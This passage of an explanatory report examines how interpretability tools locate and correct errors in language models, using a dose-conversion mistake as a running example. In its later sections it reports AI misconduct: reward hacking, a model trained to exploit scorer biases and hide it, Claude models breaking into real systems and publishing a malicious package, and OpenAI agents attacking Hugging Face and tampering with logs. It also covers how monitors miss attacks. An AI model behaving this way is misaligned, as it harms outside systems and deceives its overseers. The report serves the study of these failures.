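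Zhao and colleagues then used a graph to correct an answer. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 correctly, but then multiplied the 14 by 7 too early and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph showed that feature 91814 in the last layer, which the researchers associated with multiplication, was unusually strong. They reran the model up to that point and held the feature at zero. The model then added 7 to get 21, multiplied, and got the right answer, 147. In a second case, they strengthened a multiplication feature and changed a wrong −42 into the correct −41.

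These experiments are better evidence of a cause than the classifier's scores, because the researchers changed the computation itself. But they ran only two experiments, and a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. Holding that feature at zero may have stopped the model from writing "multiply" without changing whatever made it ignore the brackets. To find out, the researchers would have to trace the graph further back and test the change on many other expressions.

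*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer from retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper, better-connected attribution graphs than answers unfaithful to the documents, whose graphs were more fragmented. This could help with errors such as a dose copied from the wrong chart note.

### How well the tools find the right parts

*MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives researchers a common test of these tools. One part of it measures how well a method finds a circuit. Let m be the score difference between the right answer and the answer to a comparison prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

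f = (m of the circuit − m of an empty circuit) / (m of the whole model − m of an empty circuit)

If the whole model favours the right answer by 4, the empty circuit by 0 and the chosen circuit by 3, f is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes and average its distance from 1, so a perfect score is 0. On arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.75 and attribution patching with averaged gradients scored 0.00. On the harder of two sets of science questions, the best score was 0.18. They also trained a model to use a circuit they had chosen. The best method distinguished that circuit's connections from the others with an AUROC of 0.81, so it still misplaced a fair number.

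The other part tests whether a method can find a single variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The researchers replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right place, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. This worked for Llama at the best layer 65% of the time with directions trained for the purpose, 58% with selected entries of the original activation vector and 55% with sparse autoencoder features. Across the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the entries of the original vector.

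In this part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues removed every example that the model answered wrongly. The results therefore measure how well the tools find the computation behind correct answers. A tool might locate the carry step in correct sums and still fail to locate the cause of an error in another sum.

The methods have since improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on *MIB*, found that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits, and that nonlinear methods brought large gains in finding variables. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds a newer attribution method, relevance patching, to the comparison. Explaining a circuit is harder to automate. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers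 in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), people still have to do most of the work of determining what the parts of a circuit do.

A faithful circuit may also not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five models. When they built the circuits from whole attention heads and feedforward blocks, the circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, about 89% of the components that mattered for one example belonged to the circuit for the whole task. But removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with relevance patching.

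Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, were specific to a task but varied between examples of it. Removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the task's shared circuit. Sparse autoencoder features gave similar results in a smaller test on Gemma 2 2B. An engineer investigating the dose error could therefore find either a feedforward block that also serves grammar and other tasks, or a set of neurons that matters for 250 micrograms but not for 300.

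The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits of whole components with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56. If an assurance case names a single circuit for unit conversion, a reviewer should ask which method produced it and whether another method gives a similar circuit.

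### Does a successful fix identify the cause?

Suppose the engineer settles on one feedforward matrix, retrains it, and the model answers 0.25. This doesn't prove that the fault was in that matrix, because a change in one place can compensate for a fault in another. In ordinary software, for example, if a routine divides micrograms by 100 instead of 1,000, adding a line at the end of the program that divides by ten will correct the dose. But the fault is still in the routine, and the new line may make other conversions ten times too small.

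A successful fix at one location is stronger evidence that the location caused the error if the same kind of fix rarely works elsewhere. Suppose a location has a 10% chance of being the cause, and fixes at the true cause work 95% of the time. If fixes at other locations work 5% of the time, a successful fix raises that chance to 68%. If they work 90% of the time, the chance rises only to 10.5%.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found early evidence that a language model can be in the second situation. They studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The layers where restoring the activations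 raised it again supposedly held the fact. They then used ROME to write a new, false fact into various layers, and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The edits worked no better where tracing seemed to locate the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edit success had a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with the effect of restoring the activations. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason may be that there was little failure to explain, since average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. The experiment replaced true facts with false ones in an old model, so it is only indirect evidence about correcting an error in a current one.

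*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested the inference more directly. The study used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Probes identified the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads made the model more truthful, while the same method at random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this result would show that truthfulness was localized in those 16 heads.

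They then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the edit to favour true answers over false ones. At the 16 chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five also matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had done well in the probe test. The chosen heads had done better earlier because the crude edit used the same statistics that had been used to choose them.

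To check a correction, the engineer should retrain the suspected matrix, then train equally good edits at random places and see whether they fail. Showing only that leaving the other matrices alone changes nothing isn't enough. The engineer should also search for counterexamples, as debuggability requires, and formal methods can extend that search to every input in a defined set. A part that passes both tests is a much stronger candidate for the source of the error than one whose alteration fixed a single dose.

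### Parts that compensate and layers that cancel

Experiments that find little effect can also mislead, because a model can compensate for the loss of a component that matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, measured over a million tokens. The repair was imperfect, and removing a head usually left a small, noticeable change in the output scores.

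Suppose one head raises the score of "2" relative to "0" by 3. If later layers make up for 2.5 of that when the engineer removes the head, the gap changes by only 0.5. The head then looks one-sixth as important as it is in the normal run, and the engineer could dismiss the real cause. The same compensation could undermine a correction that works by removing a part, because the model may still produce the wrong answer through other parts.

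Layers also counteract each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to push in partly opposite directions. If each layer only built on the previous ones, their updates should be unrelated or point in similar directions. The cosine between neighbouring layers' updates, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. For updates of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first.

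The cancelling is selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to a small change Δ in its input. Along certain directions, the response is about λΔ for some number λ, so what remains after the layer is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

Along many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's update, λ was close to −1, so the next layer cancelled almost all of the update. Along others, λ was around 0.5, so the next layer strengthened it. Doubling the previous layer's update made the next layer counteract it more strongly, which suggests that the next layer responds to the update directly.

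This matters for the dose error because numbers and punctuation were among the tokens with the most cancelling. A sparse autoencoder might show a feature for "hundredths" at layer 12, and the engineer might take it for the wrong conversion factor, even though layer 13 removes it before it affects the answer. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several readings of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit, but they did not test this. Transcoders may work better than sparse autoencoders here, since they represent how a layer transforms its input. With either tool, the engineer should check that a suspicious feature is still present after the next layer, and then patch it to see whether the answer changes.

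### Repairing with a partial cause

People who build repair tools can reply that they don't need to find the original cause. If changing a small part of the model corrects the error and does little harm elsewhere, that part is useful whether or not the error began there. The best recent evidence for this view comes from *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which defines an error circuit as a small set of units that can be switched off to correct a model's failures while leaving its right answers mostly intact.

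The researchers work with single rows of the feedforward matrices. A training procedure learns which rows to switch off. It first compares the model's wrong solutions with corrected versions, then rewards good answers that the altered model produces on its own. A pruning step switches back on every row that does not matter, and the researchers can then retrain only the remaining rows.

One of their test sets for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "scale conversion", sounds similar to the nurse's problem. The model solved 36% of these problems at first, and 92% after the researchers switched off 0.74% of the rows. Across ten such sets and two models, accuracy rose by 56 to 94 percentage points. These scores include the problems used to find the rows, so they overstate how well the repair works on new problems.

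As a control for four of the ten sets, Liu and colleagues started from random circuits of the same size and put them through the same training. Average accuracy with these circuits was between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the error circuits. The location of the rows therefore mattered when switching them off. But the researchers did not retrain the random rows, which would have been closer to Wang and Veitch's experiment, so retraining many other sets of rows might also repair the errors.

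The circuits were only partly tied to the original wording. When Liu and colleagues rephrased the scale conversion problems and switched off the same rows, accuracy rose from 35% to 53%. Accuracy rose much more on other sets, such as from 42% to 94% on unit prices. On medical questions, retraining the error circuit raised Llama's accuracy from 0% to 81% on the questions collected for repair, but its score on the public test those questions came from stayed at 59%.

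A partial cause of this kind also explains little. Llama 3.1 8B has about a million of these rows, so 0.74% is nearly 8,000, and an engineer can't tell from a list of 8,000 rows whether the model has the wrong factor or a misplaced decimal point. Such a cause can support the claim that a repair worked on the tested problems, but it gives much less reason to expect the repair to work on "250 mcg in mg??".

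Many errors may have no lasting fault behind them. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports on 3,197 wrong steps that GPT-6 Astra located in two other models' written reasoning on hard science questions. The researchers turned each step into a short, separate question and asked it four times. For only 497 of the steps, about 16%, did the question get a wrong answer at least twice. The rest were mostly slips that depended on the surrounding text. Supplying a corrected step still helped the models reach the right final answer, whether or not the error recurred. The nurse's developer could run the same check in a minute by asking for the conversion alone, several times, in a new conversation. If the model keeps answering 0.25, the earlier text in the nurse's conversation is the first place to look.

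## What has inspection shown about failures of models in use?

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models and questions with known answers. In 2026, AI companies also inspected the activations of their own products, both before release and after serious incidents. These investigations are closer to the nurse's complaint because many started from unplanned failures.

### Turning activations into sentences

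A probe detects one property that an engineer chose in advance. An engineer who doesn't know what to look for can use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the method and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models.

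An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the following error as small as possible, averaged over many activations h:

error = |h − ĥ|²

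where ĥ is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns directly from the difference between ĥ and h. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes descriptions of an activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that leads to a small error.

The usual score compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

share explained = 1 − (error of the NLA / error of guessing the average)

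If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions left out a fair amount, which could include the cause of an error.

This training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, even if the text is false or unreadable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. They also tested whether the descriptions relied on a private code by paraphrasing them or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information.

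### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, which would teach a model to guess the user's native language and answer in it. They then found such examples in the training data.

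This is roughly what a developer would hope for with the dose error. A reading of the activations suggested a cause, and other evidence supported it. Retraining without the faulty examples would test that cause further, and would also be an attempt to correct the whole class of errors.

In another case, the right answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that figure later. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The model's own figure was right in this case, but if the nurse's model relied on a wrong figure in the same way, giving it a calculator might not correct the dose.

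The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were right more often than statements about details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. They could measure this rate only for statements about the input text, because there is no independent record of the model's "beliefs" to check other statements against.

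For the dose error, an engineer could probably trust a description that mentioned unit conversion. But the engineer needs to know whether the model is using 100 micrograms to the milligram, and NLAs often get such details wrong. Reading many tokens to look for repetition takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A conversation of 10,000 tokens would produce five million tokens of description, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical.

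They also tested NLAs on a planted fault. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this. AI agents then investigated the model, and succeeded if they found that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The results also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. With a later layer, its output mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

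### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers specific questions about an activation, such as "What is the secret word?" According to Anthropic, researchers train one by adding activations from the model under study to the oracle's residual stream at placeholder tokens, then training the oracle on questions with known answers. Some questions are about instructions that the model received but the oracle isn't given, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or ask for the words just before or after the point where the researchers took the activation.

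The main tests were four auditing tasks on fine-tuned models. In one, a model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it, and the oracle had to name the word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four. On the fourth, researchers could get the model to reveal the secret by prompting it.

The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, yet they could answer questions about the fine-tuned versions and describe the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. A developer could therefore ask an oracle what a correction had changed.

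The oracle's answer might still be wrong, because an oracle can combine clues in the activations into a conclusion that the model never reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained some oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could change their scores by about 10%. An engineer who asked "Is the model using the wrong conversion factor?" would be suggesting an answer, which makes an oracle's error harder to spot than a false statement in an NLA's unprompted description.

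### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

Secrets planted in a model may be unusually easy to find. If a model has learned to hide the word "gold", its activations may contain "gold" even though the prompt doesn't, which stands out. Ordinary errors, however, are often caused by something in the prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a pipeline for studying such errors without looking at activations.

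CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. A second language model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt, runs the first model another 30 times, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. After 10 to 15 such experiments, it writes an explanation, and a separate judge rates how well the results support the explanation.

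In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function that picks a random number by multiplying a random fraction by a value named "max" and adding one named "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the values "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model. A full investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model.

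Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test the tools that read activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Over 1,294 edits, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with an NLA and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder. No tool helped on a second model either, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Gemini's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA.

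The tools changed some predictions, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Their outputs usually mentioned the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the conversation, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output included the causal link for three.

The same paper raises doubts about the NLA audit. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the published NLA cases, including the language switching and the ignored calculation tool, to older Claude models. They left out the causes and asked for five guesses in each attempt. In at least 60% of attempts on every case, the first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had pointed to. A careful reader of the transcripts might therefore have thought of the same causes, though the NLA may still have saved time by indicating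 which guess to pursue.

This test is limited too, because it covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can change cleanly, and it excluded activation patching, which would have come close to running the experiment itself. In an accompanying post, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that people should treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence. This is fairly frank, since the team includes researchers from Anthropic, which uses such tools in its own published assessments.

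For the dose error, the developer could start with the same kind of edits, such as changing "micrograms" to "mcg", replacing 250 with 300 or deleting an earlier message, to see whether each part of the prompt matters. Repeating the edits on the corrected model would show whether the pattern had gone. Rare errors are harder to detect, since a corrected model that still gets one answer in a hundred wrong has a 74% chance of showing no error in 30 runs.

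### Monitors on realistic traffic

Unlike the tools above, probes are fast enough to run on every conversation. Google DeepMind has used them to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

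In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple probe that scored each token and averaged the scores missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains an attack of 100 tokens, and the attack's tokens score 5 while the rest score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as with no attack. A probe that instead used the highest weighted average from any ten-token window missed 3%. Training a probe on long prompts was another option, but it cost 22 times as much.

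The table compares their chosen probe with a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that read each prompt and judged it.

| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests: false alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions: false alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts: false alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks: missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
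| Attacks in very long prompts: missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation: missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised: missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was slightly worse overall, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, sending a prompt to the language model only when the probe's score was inconclusive. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

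These probes classify what the user asks for, so they couldn't have detected the wrong dose. Their results still matter to anyone who relies on a probe after a correction, because a probe that worked on short prompts failed almost completely on long ones. A hospital would change its prompts in the same way if it began pasting whole patient records into its questions.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution when told to work it out. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three capable open models and three common agent benchmarks, using a broad definition that included reasoning about hidden tests.

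The researchers compared average activations on simple invented code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. The direction was also strong in an internet text about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, which suggests that it represents something like gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the code examples. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the written reasoning, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data.

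A monitor's alarms are more reliable when misbehaviour is frequent. Suppose a probe catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If half of all runs are bad, 100 runs produce 40 correct alarms and 5 false ones. If a model instead gives a wrong dose in one of every thousand answers, the same probe produces 80 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones over 100,000 answers. A hospital checking doses would therefore need a far lower rate of false alarms than a laboratory looking for reward hacking in its training runs.

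### What Anthropic learned from its incidents

In four incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the incidents within two days of starting to read transcripts in July 2026. In their written reasoning, the models often described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first concluded that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In a longer assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

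The assessment is most critical of Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic looked for signs that the model knew the systems were real. For 234 of its actions, the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, but for 44 of these (19%) the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how much an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Activations resembled those that come before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% of the tokens in other text used for comparison.

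Anthropic calls this evidence weak. The NLA also described some of the model's later answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument at the time, so the phrase may describe only the text.

Experiments on the transcript were more informative. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly stated this in about 1% of its actions. The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, with added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which its output stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It gave up on publishing the package only when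 the evidence was unambiguous. A correction that only made the model better at recognizing real systems would therefore probably not have worked.

The effect of reminding the model of the rules faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. If a correction to the dose error depends on an instruction at the start of a conversation, it could fade in the same way, so the developer should also test it late in long conversations.

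Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It did find that it had trained the final version of Mythos 5 without some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a job was impossible instead of getting around an obstacle. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. It has since added more tasks of this kind and removed or repaired many of the flawed tasks it found.

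To check the effect of the extra tasks, the researchers trained another version of Mythos 5 with more of them, starting from a checkpoint partway through the original training. They scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the other version. This is good evidence that training on these tasks helped, because both versions started from the same checkpoint.

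The evidence from newer models is harder to interpret. In a simulated hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 21% for the older Opus 4.6. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5, which had an unusually high rate, but did worse than Opus 4.6. They also took these actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

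When one of the original incidents was replayed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay, but it continued in nearly every replay from a similar point in another incident. Someone who had tested only the first incident would have concluded that the fault had been corrected.

Anthropic therefore chose and checked its corrections mainly by examining training records and the model's behaviour. Activation readings supported the suspicion that the model's stated beliefs were unreliable, but did not reveal a mechanism that the developers could repair.

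### An investigation that relied on transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills. According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to METR's summary, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in experiments (METR, 2026).

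Transcripts were useful for establishing who did what, because the agents had coordinated in writing, but they are weaker evidence of why. Greenblatt (2026) also reports attempts to tamper with logs, so investigators can't assume that a log is complete unless the system stored it out of the agents' reach. Even an intact transcript can mislead. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the model's written reasoning was included and about half when it was removed.

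OpenAI found that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment during one training run. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes changes to training, stronger security and more monitoring of written reasoning. That monitoring could catch a repeat only if the agents again write down what they are doing.

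### Who can inspect a closed model

Anyone can study the activations of a model whose weights are public. Goodfire did so with Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for popular open models and the code to train more. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, activations are normally available only to the company's staff. Outsiders can send prompts and read the answers, which is enough for edits like CHIVE's. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check Anthropic's interpretation of it, but they can't repeat the NLA analysis without the model's activations.

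Some outsiders have more access. METR signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the Claude incidents independently. It gives METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let the investigators send its models an unusually large number of requests, which Redwood Research says made it possible to analyse so many transcripts quickly. In the summary that beSpacific reposted, METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise.

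To confirm a correction by inspecting activations, an evaluator would need the old and new weights, the logged input, and permission to run both versions of the model on new prompts of the evaluator's choice. Access to a company's transcripts and employees does not guarantee all of this, so the agreement with the company would have to include it. Without it, the evaluator can confirm that the company followed a sensible process and that the new model behaves better, but has to rely on the company's account of what changed in the activations.

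The nurse's hospital is in an even weaker position. If it uses a closed model, it can test as many conversions as it likes and ask whether an independent evaluator has examined the correction. If it uses an open model, it can hire any competent laboratory to compare the two versions, and a second laboratory can repeat the work. Even when outsiders have tested a tool on open models, somebody with access to a closed model's activations has to test it again on that model.

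## How far does a correction spread beyond the case that prompted it?

An evaluator with access to both versions of a model still has to choose which questions to ask them. Researchers who edit single facts in trained models have settled on four measures, which also suit other kinds of correction.

| Measure | Question for the corrected model | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the case | "Convert 250 micrograms to milligrams" | 0.25 mg |
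| Success on rewordings | "What's 250 mcg in mg?" | 0.25 mg |
| Success on implied facts | "A patient takes 250 micrograms four times a day. How many milligrams is that?" | 1 mg |
| No change elsewhere | "Convert 250 centimetres to metres" | 2.5 m, as before |

The measure usually called efficacy or reliability tests the case claim. Generalization and portability sample the class claim, and locality samples the side-effect claim. The right answer to the question about centimetres is 2.5, so a model that had only learned to avoid "2.5" would get it wrong.

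A correction can spoil more answers than it repairs, even if its side effects are rare. Suppose the model gets 5% of conversions wrong, and the correction repairs half of these but spoils one in fifty of the right answers. Over 1,000 conversions, it repairs 25 answers and spoils 19. If the model had been wrong only 1% of the time, the same correction would repair 5 answers and spoil about 20.

### What a direct edit guarantees

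*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, the best-known method for editing a model directly. ROME treats W, the second matrix of a feedforward layer, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that enters W at one token, and the value Wk is the vector that the layer then adds to the residual stream.

For the dose error, an engineer might want to store the fact that a microgram is a thousandth of a milligram. The engineer runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "microgram" and averages the keys at that word, which gives k\*. A search then finds a value v\* that makes the model complete the sentence with "thousandth". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "microgram is a", so that the model goes on treating it as a unit. Finally, the engineer replaces W with

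W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by the stored key gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the result is

W′k = Wk + r(v\* − Wk\*), where r = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

so another key gets a share r of the same change. In a toy case with two numbers per key, C equal to the identity matrix and k\* = (3, 4), the key (3, 3) gets 84% of the change and the key (4, −3) gets none. Including C keeps r small for the keys that are common in ordinary text.

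The guarantee therefore covers only one matrix multiplied by one vector. It holds only approximately even for the edited sentence, because the key in a real prompt differs slightly from the average k\*. The formula contains nothing about daily totals or tablets. If the nurse types "mcg", the key may be so different that r is near zero and the edit has almost no effect.

The edit can also affect questions it wasn't meant to change. A model processes text from left to right, so its key at "microgram" can't depend on the words after it. Two questions with the same wording up to that word therefore get the same change there, whether the rest is about milligrams or the history of the unit. The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the reverse statement, here that a milligram is 1,000 micrograms, needs a separate edit.

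On the first measure, ROME succeeded on 99.8% of the edited statements in a standard test of 10,000 records with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Why the published scores were too high

Such scores depend on how researchers mark the answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took public quiz questions that a model had got wrong, edited in the right answers with six methods, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. The average success rate for Llama 2 7B was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier papers.

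One cause was teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct answer token by token and checking its prediction at each step. Suppose the correct dose is "0.25", made of the tokens "0", "." and "25", but the model would answer "2.5" on its own. It gets the first token wrong, but the test then supplies "0", and the model may well predict "." and "25" correctly. It would then score 67% for matching two of the three tokens, even though its own answer would be ten times the correct dose.

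The other large cause of inflated scores was that the old tests cut off the output at the length of the right answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the stored answer "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The old tests scored only the first part. With a task instruction before the question, the editing method ROME had a success rate on Llama 3 8B of 78% when the researchers cut the answer to length and 56% when they let the model generate until it stopped on its own.

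GRACE stores corrections outside the model's original weights and looks them up. Adding an instruction to the prompt lowered its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. A hospital's system would normally put instructions before every question.

Developers also find errors one at a time, so they may edit the same model repeatedly. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success was 9.3%, although one fine-tuning method reached 40.5%. The average score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 21%. A smaller experiment used MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts. The first batch of 20 corrections worked well initially but deteriorated as later batches were added, so a developer who tested each correction only on the day of the edit would have missed the decline.

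These studies tested older methods on models from 2023 and 2024, and Yang and colleagues did not test corrections placed in the prompt. But the marking problems apply to any claim about a correction, and they are easy to avoid.

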